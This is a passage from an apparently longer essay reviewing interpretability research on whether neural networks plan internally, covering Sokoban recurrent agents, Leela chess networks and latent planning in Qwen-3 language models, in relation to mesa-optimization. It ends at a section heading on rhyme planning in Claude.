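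Storing the answers isn't practical either. A level with 40 open squares and four boxes has 91,390 arrangements of the boxes and 36 places for the player, or about 3.3 million positions. A table with the right move for every position in 900,000 such levels would have about three trillion entries. A network with about a million parameters needs something more compact, such as good heuristics or a procedure that works out a solution at runtime. In Sokoban, unlike in regression, the network also has actions whose consequences it could compare.

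### An agent without a built-in planner

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a recurrent network called a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC) to play Sokoban. "Model-free" means that they gave the network neither the rules of the game nor a component for simulating moves.

A small encoder turns the picture of the board into a grid of numbers. Several recurrent layers then process this grid. Each layer keeps a state laid out like the board, with a set of numbers for every square. It updates each square's numbers using the 3×3 patch around that square, with the same parameters everywhere on the board. Each layer also receives a summary of the whole board, which lets distant squares influence each other quickly.

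The network runs the whole stack of layers several times before each move. Guez and colleagues call each run a tick. With three ticks, the new state is

s′ = f(f(f(s, i), i), i)

where i is the encoded picture, s is the state left over from the previous move and f is one run through the stack. Their main version, DRC(3,3), has three layers and three ticks, which gives it nine layers of sequential computation per move.

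The network's output is a probability for each move and a forecast v of the reward to come. Training uses an ordinary form of reinforcement learning, which changes the parameters in proportion to

(g − v) ∇ log π(a)

where π(a) is the probability that the network gave to the action it took and g is an estimate of the reward that followed. Actions that turn out better than the forecast become more likely. The agent earns 10 points for solving a level and 1 for putting a box on a target, loses 1 for pushing a box off a target, and pays a small charge for every step. It has 120 steps to place four boxes. Nothing in the reward refers to planning.

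### Recurrence, training levels and size

The table shows the share of unseen levels that different networks solved after 20 million and one billion steps of training.

| Network | 20 million steps | One billion steps |
|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | 80% | 99% |
| ResNet (deep feed-forward network) | 14% | 96% |
| Plain convolutional feed-forward network | 25% | 92% |
| I2A (simulates moves with a learned model) | 21% | 84% |
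| Recurrent network without a grid-shaped state | 5% | 74% |
| ATreeC (has the structure of a search tree) | 1% | 57% |
| VIN (has the structure of a classical planning method) | 12% | 56% |

Recurrence alone can't explain the DRC's success, since a recurrent network with a flat list of numbers as its state did worse than both feed-forward networks. The networks designed for planning also did worse than the feed-forward ones, so training produced something better than the built-in planning structure.

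In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained a DRC(3,3) with 1.29 million parameters and a ResNet with 3.07 million. After two billion steps, the DRC solved 76.6% of a set of medium-difficulty levels and the ResNet solved 59.4%. A larger number of parameters can't explain the DRC's lead, but the two networks differ in too many other ways for this comparison to isolate the effect of recurrence.

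Guez and colleagues also compared three ways to spend nine layers of computation per move. A single layer repeated nine times did worst. DRC(9,1), which runs nine different layers once each, learned more slowly at first than DRC(3,3) but reached a similar score on ordinary levels. After training on medium levels, DRC(9,1) scored 94% and DRC(3,3) scored 91.5%. Reusing parameters within a move therefore isn't necessary. This is consistent with the argument that a search needs a loop to be compact, because DRC(9,1) still reuses its nine layers at every move.

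Guez and colleagues varied task diversity by training the same network on 900,000, 10,000 or 1,000 levels, going through the smaller sets many times. After training on 10,000 levels, DRC(3,3)'s success rate was 6.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on training levels. For DRC(1,1), which has one layer and one tick, the gap was 33.5 points. Both gaps grew as the training set shrank.

Networks trained on only 1,000 levels also solved a smaller share of their own training levels than networks trained on larger sets. That would be surprising if they were simply memorizing, since a smaller set is easier to memorize. Guez and colleagues suggest that a network has to solve a level at least once before it can learn from success, and that a larger set contains more easy levels that prepare it for the hard ones. If so, variety makes a solution easier for training to reach, as it did when Kim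 and colleagues mixed different kinds of regression problem.

Since only the number of training levels changed, this experiment isolates the effect of task diversity. But it measures how many levels the networks solve, which doesn't show whether they plan. Better heuristics could also narrow the gap in performance between training levels and new ones, and Guez and colleagues didn't examine the internal computations of the networks trained on few levels.

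The effect of size is harder to interpret because DRC(3,3) has about 300,000 more parameters than DRC(1,1) and also does about three times as much computation per move. Either difference could explain why it generalizes better. It kept its advantage when both networks learned by imitating an expert and made similar numbers of errors on small training sets. When tested on levels with seven boxes instead of the four used in training, DRC(3,3) lost 3.5% of its performance and DRC(1,1) lost 18.5%.

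The best of these networks, DRC(9,1), solved 80% of the hardest levels in under 48 minutes of computing time. A hand-written tree search that used a DRC(1,1) to suggest moves solved 94%, but took ten hours.

### Reading and changing the plan

Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour alone. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues examined the internals of a DRC(3,3), starting by training probes for two concepts. For each square, one probe predicted whether the agent would later step onto it and, if so, from which direction. The other predicted whether the agent would later push a box off it and, if so, in which direction.

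Each probe read only the 32 numbers that one layer stores for one square and had 160 parameters, so it could hardly have worked out a plan by itself. Probes that received the board instead of the network's activations did far worse. Giving a probe the surrounding 3×3 patch of activations barely helped, which suggests the network stores each piece of its plan on the square where the move will happen. In a similar network, Taufeeque and colleagues could predict over 90% of box pushes 50 steps in advance.

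Bush and colleagues then read the probes after each tick to see how the plan formed. Routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets until they met, often for several boxes at once. This resembles a parallel version of bidirectional search, a standard method for reducing the work of a search. In some levels, the agent first planned an obvious but impossible route, then replaced it with a longer one. In others, it changed which box would go to which target.

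The gradual improvement in these selected examples also appeared in a larger test. The researchers kept the agent still for five steps in each of 1,000 levels, which gave it 15 extra ticks, and the probes became steadily better at predicting what the agent would eventually do. This alone shows only that the network was settling on a plan, but the agent also solves more levels after such a pause, which suggests that the plan was getting better.

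To test whether the plans affect behaviour, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. The agent normally chose the short route. The researchers added the probe's "never" direction to the activations on the short route, and the probe's direction for the appropriate movement to those at the start of the long route. The table shows how often the agent then solved the level by the long route, and how often it did so after edits of similar size in random directions.

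| Edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, trained probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, random direction | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, trained probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random direction | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The random edits varied widely in their effect, but the trained edits did better in every layer, so the agent's behaviour depends on the stored plan.

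These levels were simple and made for the purpose. Taufeeque and colleagues edited the network's state for single squares at 24,000 moments in difficult standard levels and redirected a box as intended in 49.3% of cases. The rate rose to 82.5% when they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success in any of them. The agent often refused a push that would have trapped the box. When the researchers stopped editing, it usually formed a better plan and followed it. The agent may have been replanning continually, or it may have drawn on the original plan, which was still in the rest of the network's state because the researchers had changed only one square.

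Bush and colleagues also examined when plans appear in training. They saved a copy of the network after every million training steps, up to 50 million, and gave each copy five extra steps of computation before its first move. The better the probes could predict a copy's future moves, the more that copy tended to benefit from the extra computation. Many abilities improve together early in training, so the correlation doesn't prove that one caused the other, but we would expect it if the network used the extra time to work on its plan.

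In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (October 2026), Du and Chung gave groups of AI agents a trained Sokoban network and asked them whether it plans. The agents had no access to the 2025 paper or the internet. On average, they recovered 8.33 of 11 findings from the paper. They did best at finding representations of future moves, were weaker on interventions and missed the bidirectional planning.

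This isn't an independent replication, because Chung co-wrote both papers and the scoring counted matches with the original findings. The 2025 paper might also have been in the AI agents' training data. If so, that apparently wasn't enough to recover the findings, because a rival system using one of the same language models recovered only 6.1% of them.

### How the weights extend a route

Probes show where a plan is, but not how the network builds it. In 2025, Taufeeque and colleagues traced part of this process through the weights. Each of the three layers of DRC(3,3) has 32 channels, and a channel holds one number for every square of the board. They found that 59 of the 96 channels store routes. Some are active wherever the network plans to push a box to the right.

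To build a route, the network's encoder first activates a few squares next to each box and target. Small filters in the recurrent layers then copy this activity to the neighbouring square in the direction of the push. One set of filters extends routes forwards from the boxes, and another extends them backwards from the targets. Weaker filters pass activity between the channels for different directions, which lets a route turn. Routes therefore tend to turn only when they can't continue straight. These filters represent part of the rules of Sokoban, because they encode where a box ends up after a push.

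Walls produce negative activity. If a route runs into a wall, the same filters that extended the route carry the negative activity back along it, which erases the last few steps. In one level, a route grew upwards from a junction, turned and hit a wall. The negative activity travelled back and weakened the upward route until another route from the junction could replace it. When the researchers forced the activity at the wall to be positive, the network failed to backtrack and planned a route through the wall.

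When two routes compete, the channels for different directions suppress each other on the same square, and the stronger one stays active. Taufeeque and colleagues built a level in which a box could reach its target equally well by going down then right or right then down. Both routes were active at first, but within a few steps one suppressed the other. When the researchers removed the connections between the two channels, both routes stayed active.

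A square may also belong to two routes at different times, for instance if one box has to pass through it before another. The network stores the later push in a separate long-term channel, where the earlier push can't suppress it, and moves it to a short-term channel once the first box has passed through.

Four more networks trained from different random starting points had the same kinds of filters and the same competition between directions. But the researchers couldn't interpret 21 of the 96 channels, and their account explains how the network finds a route for a box better than how it chooses which box to move first.

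### State and time to think

A feed-forward network has to finish its plan in one pass and start over at the next move. The DRC can keep a partial plan in its state and continue it. If the agent stays still for six steps, DRC(3,3) can run 63 layers in sequence before its first move, instead of nine, with no additional parameters. Memory here holds the network's unfinished computation, as in the 2019 argument for state, rather than mainly the examples it holds in image classification.

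Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) attribute the Sokoban network's 4.7% gain from extra time to six repeats of the first image instead of ten. The gain seems to come mainly from avoiding hasty pushes. In levels that the agent solved only with extra time, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early when it didn't have that time. The gain was larger in levels with longer solutions, but performance fell slightly beyond 16 extra steps.

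The trained agent also gains extra time to compute by sometimes walking in a circle near the start of a level without touching a box, even though each step lowers its score by 0.1 points in this version of the game. Taufeeque and colleagues recorded 13,702 such cycles. The agent's plan was worse than usual when a cycle began and improved faster during the cycle than during other steps. Forcing the agent to wait for six steps at the start of the level removed about 75% of the early cycles. When the researchers replaced a cycle with an equally long wait, the agent then followed the same path as it had after the cycle for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels.

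They also trained networks that could choose to do nothing for a smaller penalty than moving. The smaller this penalty was, the more often the networks stood still instead of circling, while the total time spent on both hardly changed. Most cycles therefore seem to exist to give the network time, though a few may be accidental.

This is a small example of a time penalty that does not eliminate runtime planning. The penalty for six extra steps is 0.6 points and solving a level earns 10, so waiting raises the expected score if it increases the chance of success by more than about six percentage points. The true threshold is lower, because an agent that fails to solve a level loses points until time runs out.

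A network can plan without keeping state between moves, however. Taufeeque and colleagues trained a probe on their ResNet, which has no memory of earlier moves, and it predicted future box pushes about as well as the probe on the DRC. The F1 scores, which combine how many pushes a probe finds with how often its predictions are right, were 84.5% for the ResNet and 86.4% for the DRC, although the two probes were tested on levels of different difficulty. The ResNet's plan improved over its early and middle layers but not from one move to the next. This suggests that a deep enough network can form a plan in a single pass, and that state matters for continuing the plan over several moves.

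Recurrent state doesn't remove every limit either. The researchers tested DRC(3,3) on larger boards with a long zigzag corridor. It solved boards up to 15×15 but failed at 16×16, however much computation time it had. In 2025, Taufeeque and colleagues found that multiplying the weights of the recurrent filters by 1.2 let the network solve zigzags up to 25×25. The original network had enough time but couldn't keep such a long route stable in its state.

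The same paper tests how much the trained network relies on its state. The researchers erased what the 59 route channels had carried over from earlier moves and let the network recompute them from the previous picture alone. The solve rate fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, and doing it to a random 37 of the route channels reduced it by 41.3%. But a network that has learned to use its memory will do worse without it, and one trained without memory might have learned to manage.

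Guez and colleagues trained a DRC(1,1) whose state they reset before every move, but only to help them sort levels by difficulty. They used the levels it failed in ten attempts to create the medium set. The network still solved about 95% of ordinary levels, so most of those levels don't require memory. To test whether planning depends on state, researchers would need to train matching networks with and without the reset and compare the plans inside them. The published comparisons instead change the architecture or erase the memory after training.

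### Comparing routes and representing a goal

Taufeeque and colleagues came to different conclusions about search in their two papers. In 2024, they defined it as generating several complete or partial plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and choosing the one with the highest value. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network didn't do this. They couldn't find a value attached to each plan, and the thinking time the network needed for a level was only weakly related to the number of positions that A\*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine. In 2025, after tracing the network's filters, they claimed to have shown the existence of mesa-optimizers that act in an environment.

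The later evidence gives good reason to think that the network compares alternatives. It can represent two routes for a box at once, and removing the competition between them leaves the choice unresolved. But the comparison is crude, because it is between directions on a single square and fixed differences in the weights help break ties.

It is less clear whether the network represents an objective. Taufeeque and colleagues interpret the activity in the route channels as a learned value, since targets support a route and obstacles count against it. But this value doesn't include the penalty for each step. The network favors shorter routes because they connect first. If a route grows by two squares per tick from each end, an eight-square gap closes after two ticks and a 16-square gap after four, without the network measuring either gap.

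The network's planning can still count as search even though it doesn't score each route. Breadth-first search, a textbook algorithm, doesn't score routes either, and it finds the shortest one by exploring nearby squares first. It does need to test whether it has reached the goal, and the target signals in the Sokoban network play a similar role. The network can also pursue different targets in different levels with the same weights, so it comes closer to representing a goal than the transformers whose weights have the squared-error formula built in. However, the aim of pushing boxes onto targets is built into the filters, and nobody has shown that changing a stored objective would make the same circuit plan for something else.

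The Sokoban agent thus comes much closer to the strict definition than the regression networks do, at least when it plans a route for one box. There is less evidence that it evaluates whole solutions. In one level described in the 2024 paper, it keeps trying to put two boxes onto the same target. It would presumably reject that plan if it scored complete plans by how many targets they fill.

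## Chess: look-ahead in a network of fixed depth

Unlike the Sokoban network, a plain chess network can't carry a partial plan from one move to the next. Hubinger and colleagues still expected that it would plausibly need something like an internal tree search to play well. Researchers have since shown that such networks can play well, and have looked inside one for signs of search.

### Strong play without a built-in search

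In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to reproduce the evaluations of Stockfish 16, the strongest chess engine at the time. Stockfish searches through possible continuations. For positions from 10 million games on the website Lichess, it had 50 milliseconds to estimate the chance of winning after each legal move. This produced 15.3 billion estimates, which would take Stockfish about 8,864 days to compute one after another. The largest transformer, with 270 million parameters and 16 layers, learned to predict the estimate from the position and the move.

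To choose a move in position s, the program runs the transformer once for every legal move a and picks the one with the highest prediction Q(s, a):

move = argmax over a of Q(s, a)

Ordinary code therefore compares the moves, and nothing outside the transformer simulates the game any further. Playing this way, the transformer reached a grandmaster-level blitz rating of 2895 against people on Lichess. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, although only 1.33% of their starting positions had appeared in its training data, so it can't have memorized most of the answers.

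Ruoss and colleagues also ran a tournament that included Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. Leela's network has a policy output, which gives each legal move a probability, and a value output, which estimates how the game will end. A hand-written tree search uses both to decide which continuations to explore, but Leela can also play from either output alone.

| Program | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
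|---|---|---|
| Largest transformer of Ruoss and colleagues | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Leela, policy only | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela, value only | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela with tree search | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish, 50 milliseconds per legal move | 2711 | 99.8% |

These ratings aren't comparable with the Lichess rating against people, but the differences between them are meaningful. A player rated d points below an opponent can expect to score 1/(1 + 10^(d/400)) of the points. The transformer is rated 412 points below the version of Stockfish that produced its training data, so its expected score against that version is about 9%.

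Some of the transformer's failures show that it can rate a position as winning without having a plan to win it. The training data gave every forced checkmate a winning chance of 100%, whether it took three moves or five. Several moves in a won position can therefore score equally well, and the transformer may switch between ways of winning without completing any of them. It also doesn't receive the earlier positions of the game, so it can't detect when a repetition is about to cause a draw. For games on Lichess, Ruoss and colleagues added code that checks for repetitions and lets Stockfish choose the move when the top five all appear to be winning. The transformer therefore had a little outside help in reaching its rating of 2895. A chess master who reviewed the games also found occasional tactical mistakes.

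This is precomputation on a very large scale, because Stockfish searched before training and the transformer stored an approximation of the results. The form of that approximation is less clear. Among smaller transformers with equal parameter counts, those with 8, 16 and 32 layers solved about 80% of puzzles, while those with two and four solved 54.7% and 40.5%. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that successive layers might carry out successive steps of a search, but heuristics that build on one another would also need several layers.

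### Future moves inside Leela's network

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines what Leela's policy network, a strong chess player, computes without tree search. The network is a transformer with 15 layers and about 109 million parameters, and its input sequence has one position for each of the 64 squares. It scores a move using only its final activations at the squares where the piece starts and lands. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network might also store information about future moves at the squares those moves involve.

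To find positions that simple heuristics would get wrong, they started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning first move and a known best continuation. They kept a puzzle only if a much weaker network, with 390,000 parameters, gave each of the winning side's moves at most 10% probability and Leela gave each at least 50%. The opponent's reply also had to be fairly obvious. About 22,500 puzzles remained.

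In one of these, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. Jenner and colleagues count each side's turn as one move, so the rook's move is the third.

For each puzzle, they changed the position slightly, for instance by removing a pawn, so that the winning move no longer worked but the weaker network's output hardly changed. They then ran Leela on the original puzzle and replaced its activations on one square, in one layer, with those from the altered position. They measured how much this changed the log odds of the winning move, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability Leela assigned to that move.

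Replacing the layer 10 activations on the third move's landing square lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce p from 50% to 13%. Apart from the altered square and the landing squares of the first and third moves, replacing the activations on even the most sensitive square in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average. In puzzles like the example, then, the decision to move the knight to g6 depends heavily on the network's activations on h4, which is still empty.

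One attention head, the twelfth in layer 12, often carries information from the third move's landing square back to the first move's. Setting the single attention weight for this connection to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, and did far more damage than zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights.

Jenner and colleagues also found 78 attention heads that follow the moves of knights, bishops or rooks. They took the heads matching the type of piece that makes the third move and blocked the information those heads carried out of its landing square. This lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles with longer continuations. Blocking the heads for other piece types had little effect, so the network seems to use the matching heads to work out what a piece could do from its future square.

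A probe given the landing square of the first move identified the landing square of the third with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on a network with random parameters. Together with the interventions, this is strong evidence that Leela represents a future move and uses it to choose the current one.

The evidence is strongest for puzzles in which the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because the first move is a sacrifice. These make up 83% of the selected puzzles but only 47% of the original ones. Where the two squares differed, most effects were much weaker, and the single weight in layer 12 mattered less than the rest of its head. Part of the mechanism may therefore be specialized for sacrifices. Jenner and colleagues also examined only the best line of play in each puzzle, so they didn't test whether the network compares it with other lines, which they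 would call search.

### How far ahead, and along how many lines

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, applied the same methods to longer puzzles. The fifth move's landing square affected Leela's choice in most types of puzzle. The seventh move's landing square (the player's own fourth move) had only a small effect, and a probe could identify it only slightly better than in a random network. The seventh move therefore seems to be close to the limit of Leela's look-ahead.

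The head in layer 12 also carried information back from the fifth move and sometimes the seventh. This depended more on which moves shared a landing square than on how far ahead they were, so the network seems to reuse one mechanism at different distances. But this head was more important in lines that ended in checkmate, while another head in the same layer played a similar role in lines that didn't. Leela's look-ahead therefore seems to consist of several specialized routines, unlike a textbook tree search, which applies one uniform procedure.

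To test whether Leela considers alternative lines of play, Cruz looked for puzzles in which it gave at least 30% probability to each of two first moves and each move led to a clear continuation. Only about 600 of more than four million Lichess puzzles met all the conditions. Disturbing the activations on the square where one line's third move lands often raised the probability of the other line's first move. This suggests that Leela looks ahead along both lines.

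This is weaker evidence that the network compares the two lines. The probabilities of all legal moves add up to one, so anything that weakens one line makes the other more likely, even if the network never compares them before its output. The effects also varied between types of puzzle, and the largest group had only 111 examples. Cruz acknowledges that the results can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

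Better evidence of how Leela handles alternatives comes from Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, who studied a newer Leela network. They split its computation into a large number of features, such as one that becomes active on squares an enemy rook defends. For each of the two most likely moves in a position, they found the 100 features that most affected its probability. On average, the overlap was

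shared features / features in either set = 7.05%

so the two moves had about 13 of their 100 features in common. In positions where the network strongly preferred one move, removing a feature changed later features for the same move by 67.1% on average, but features for the rival move by only 1.8%.

The network therefore seems to assess its candidate moves largely in parallel and compare them mainly at the output. Separate scoring doesn't establish that it is searching, because an image classifier also scores "cat" and "dog" separately, just as a tree search scores its candidates. The more relevant test is whether the network scores a move by following its consequences. Leela appears to do this for at least some candidates, but these experiments don't show it generating a set of lines and scoring the final position of each. The Sokoban network provides clearer evidence of comparison, because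 its competing routes suppress each other before it acts.

### Correct solutions that caution overrides

A network that looks ahead may still not play the move it finds. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read Leela's top-ranked move at each layer by setting the contributions of all later layers to zero. Playing strength rose with depth, from a rating of 993 at layer 5 to 1082 at layer 10, 1670 at layer 13 and 2268 for the full network. But in some puzzles, an intermediate layer ranked the right move first and the final output didn't. Sandmann and colleagues used the selection criteria of Jenner and colleagues to collect 23,601 puzzles that Leela solved and 8,648 "forgotten" puzzles of this kind, including many checkmates in two.

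Look-ahead still worked in the forgotten puzzles. The third move's landing square had an unusually large effect on the probability of the right move, and a probe could identify it with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. The important weight in layer 12 also still mattered.

The winning line also involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, and in 68.3% Leela played a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues found that the late layers increasingly favour moves that protect the king and reduce the opponent's threats. When they shifted the activations in layer 13 so that the network gave less weight to those threats, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

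This intervention supports the explanation that a learned preference for safety overrides the solution, but its effect isn't very specific. Most of the solutions are aggressive, so a general push towards aggression could produce them without restoring the original calculation. In a more ordinary set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change solved 34.4% of those that no layer had solved. In total, it solved 519 additional puzzles and caused 129 new failures.

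Lin and colleagues traced a similar mistake in the newer network. White could give checkmate by capturing a pawn on h7 with the queen, but the network gave this move a probability of only 28.8% and preferred a pawn capture at 35.8%. Removing White's pawn on g2, which plays no part in the checkmate, raised the probability of the queen move to 91.7%. Leaving the pawn on the board and removing only the feature that detects it had nearly the same effect. Lin and colleagues concluded that the network had given too much weight to defence. They tested only one position, but removing the feature identifies the cause more precisely than the change to layer 13 does.

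These failures make Leela hard to classify as a mesa-optimizer on the strict reading. In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, Leela's value output gives a better chance of winning after the right move than after the move it chose. But getting these values requires running the network again on each new position. In the single pass that selects a move, look-ahead and stored preferences both influence the result, and neither always prevails. This is close to the mixture of search and shortcuts that *Clarifying mesa-optimization* describes.

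### When engineers build the search in

Leela is also relevant to the 2019 condition on hard-coded search. Hubinger and colleagues suggested that engineers could write the search procedure and leave the network to provide only the objective. The more optimization the built-in procedure does, the less the network has to do. They gave the example of Monte Carlo tree search, which AlphaZero and Leela use. It explores many continuations from the current position and visits a move more often if the policy gives it a high probability or if it leads to positions with a high predicted value.

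Leela's network was thus meant to work inside an explicit tree search, and it learned to look ahead anyway. This counts against the idea that built-in search removes the incentive for a network to do its own. The training objective suggests why. If N(a) is the number of times the search visits move a, Leela's developers train the policy p to match the share of visits each move receives:

target(a) = N(a) / Σ N(b)

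loss = −Σ target(a) log p(a)

The sums run over all legal moves. Suppose the search makes 1,000 visits, 900 of them to a sacrifice that looks bad at first but wins three moves later. The loss is lowest if the policy gives the sacrifice a probability of 90% before any search. To do this, the network must either recognize such sacrifices from stored patterns or work out their consequences itself. Here the built-in search favors look-ahead in the network, because the network is trained to predict the search's results.

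The same reasoning applies to distillation, and Leela's look-ahead shows that distillation can produce something other than stored heuristics. According to Jenner and colleagues, the version they studied learned from an earlier model's searches, but this gives it nearly the same objective.

The forgotten puzzles fit this explanation too. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the training search on them, it spent an average of 93.1% of its visits on the right move. Training on those positions would therefore have rewarded the network for following its look-ahead. Sandmann and colleagues think the preference for safety comes from more typical positions, where playing safe is usually sensible.

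Still, one case can't settle whether built-in search makes mesa-optimization less likely. In Leela's training, the loss applies to the policy's own prediction, before any search. The 2019 suggestion also covers systems in which the search is part of the trained model and the loss applies only to the final result. In such a system, the network might only need to supply rough evaluations, because the search would correct them before they affected the loss. Some of the networks in the Sokoban comparison had planning structures of this kind, but Guez and colleagues measured how many levels they solved, not whether their other layers had learned to look ahead.

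The claim is also about degree. Leela might look ahead less than it would have without a built-in search, but there is no matching network trained without one to compare it with. The transformer of Ruoss and colleagues isn't a suitable comparison because its training data also came from a search. Jenner and colleagues raise the possibility that this transformer looks ahead internally, but nobody seems to have checked. A proper control would have Leela's architecture and learn only from game results, with no search choosing its moves or providing its targets. Even then, the result might not apply to other tasks, because chess favours look-ahead unusually strongly.

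How much a network gains from its own look-ahead probably depends on how much search the engine can run at each move. With enough search, Leela's engine solves forgotten puzzles despite the policy's poor suggestions. With little search, the suggestions matter much more because they determine which moves the search explores first. A limit on computation can therefore make look-ahead inside the network more valuable, if a single forward pass does work that would otherwise take many visits. This is an exception to the 2019 expectation that time penalties discourage runtime optimization, because the alternative to the network's look-ahead is a slower search outside it.

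## Language models: planning within the forward pass as models grow

Writing sometimes requires looking ahead. The choice between "a" and "an" depends on the next word, and a poet who ignores the rhyme until the end of a line may find that no word fits. But a language model generates one token at a time, and its pretraining scores each token separately, so it might choose each token only to suit the text so far. Researchers have therefore looked inside language models for representations of later words that influence the choice of earlier ones, and have asked whether this becomes more common as models grow.

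### When a future word counts as a plan

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) set two conditions for latent planning, meaning planning that a model doesn't write out. First, an internal representation of a word must cause the model to produce that word later than the next token, which they call forward planning. Second, the same representation must cause the model to write a context that suits the word, which they call backward planning.

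For example, a model that has read "The capital of Texas" may already represent Austin, and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. This would meet only the first condition, because the next word, "is", would be the same for any capital.

Decoding a future word with a probe meets neither condition. If a model always wrote 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe could predict its tokens far in advance, even though the task requires no planning. A probe may also read information that the model never uses. Hanna and Ameisen illustrated this by repeating an experiment by Dong and colleagues in which a model continues a children's story by introducing an animal. From the last token of the prompt, a probe could often identify which of four animals Llama-3 8B was about to mention, with F1 scores of 0.6 to 0.7. They replaced all the activations at that token with those from a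 prompt that had led to a different animal. In every model they tested, the output switched to that animal less than 10% of the time.

This doesn't rule out a plan stored at earlier tokens, which the intervention did not alter. But the sentences showed little sign of preparation. For example, one introduced a "small, curious fox", and those adjectives would suit many other animals.

### Choosing an article before the noun

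The main task uses descriptions such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which the model should complete with "an accountant". It has to choose the article one token before the noun. Of the 458 descriptions, 105 require "an". In a second task, the model reads that there were five dogs but four went away, and has to continue "Now there" with "is" or "are" before giving the number.

Hanna and Ameisen tested five models from the open Qwen-3 family, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. A model that always chose "a" would be right for 77% of the descriptions, so they measured recall for each word, which is how often the model predicted that word when it was required. All the models had a recall above 0.8 for "a", but they differed greatly on the less common words.

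| Parameters | Recall of "an" | Recall of "is" | Features for the coming noun in "an" cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 1.7 billion | None: always choose "a" | Fail | Very few |
| 4 billion | Partial | Just below chance | Many when right, far fewer when wrong |
| 8 billion | Partial, higher than at 4 billion | Perfect | Many when right, far fewer when wrong |
| 14 billion | Above 0.8 | Perfect | Many, whether right or wrong |

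So only the 14-billion-parameter model succeeds reliably on both tasks. The smaller models could calculate the number but didn't use it to choose the verb. Every model gave the right number after the correct verb, and the smaller ones gave it even after the wrong verb, producing phrases like "there are 1 dog".

### Switching the planned word off and on

To trace how a future noun affects the article, Hanna and Ameisen split the models' computation into features. Each transformer layer contains a small feed-forward network whose individual units often respond to several unrelated concepts. A transcoder is an additional network that learns to reproduce the feed-forward network's output from its input, using a much longer list of numbers that are mostly zero:

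z = f(W₁h + b₁),  output ≈ W₂z + b₂

Here h is the input to the feed-forward network, z is the list of 163,840 features, f is a simple nonlinear function, and training sets the W's and b's. Because few features are active at once, each tends to represent a single concept. Researchers identify the concept from the texts that activate the feature most and the words it makes more likely. To change a feature, they edit z to get z′ and add W₂(z′ − z) to the output of the feed-forward network.

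In the 14-billion-parameter model, the description of financial records activates features for "accountant" before the model writes the article "an". These features activate others that promote "an". Hanna and Ameisen set the noun features to zero in cases the models had got right, and "an" became less likely. They also multiplied the same kind of features by five in cases the models had got wrong, and "an" became much more likely. Amplifying randomly chosen features didn't help.

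The amplification also worked in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, so they contain part of the mechanism. Their noun features can influence the choice of article but often don't become active. Neither intervention had much effect on cases requiring "a", presumably because the models choose the more common article by default.

A simpler explanation would be that the "accountant" feature raises the probability of "an" without going through intermediate features. To test this, Hanna and Ameisen amplified the noun features while freezing all the others. The effect was much weaker and reduced performance as often as it improved it, so the intermediate features seem to matter. The model might also treat "an accountant" as one long word, but they reply that this is much less plausible for "is 1 dog", where the models use a similar mechanism.

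### Couplets and short phrases

Rhyming couplets require planning over a longer distance. Hanna and Ameisen gave the models 985 first lines and had them write the second. The larger models rhymed more than half the time. The 14-billion-parameter model rhymed about 60% of the time, or 80% if matching vowels count as a rhyme.

For most of these rhymes, the larger models began the second line without much influence from the rhyme. Near the end of the line, features that detect an approaching line ending directed attention back to the end of the first line. This brought the rhyming sound forward, and the model then produced a matching word.

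The researchers tested for planning by suppressing the features for the original rhyme at the end of the first line and amplifying those for a different one. The 8- and 14-billion-parameter models switched to the new rhyme up to about 40% of the time, which is evidence of forward planning. The intervention also changed the words leading up to the rhyme. But when the researchers removed the last word and had the steered model fill it in again, it produced the new rhyme about equally often after the altered words and after the original ones. The altered words didn't seem to lead to the new rhyme any better than the original words did. This test may miss a weak effect, because the steering pushes the model towards the new rhyme in both cases.

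In a minority of couplets, features for a specific word, such as "night", were active before the phrase "in the night". Hanna and Ameisen amplified such features while the models continued fragments of children's stories. In one continuation, a girl originally saw a cat and started to follow it. With the "night" feature amplified, she "saw a cat in the night". Amplifying a feature for "dream" similarly led to "had a recurring dream".

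Larger models more often produced the chosen word and adapted the preceding phrase to it. But even at 14 billion parameters, only about 10% of the outputs did both and remained coherent. Hanna and Ameisen suspect that the features promote familiar phrases ending in the chosen word. If so, much of the preparation is precomputation, because the model learned during training which words usually lead up to a word like "night".

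### Rhyme planning in Claude

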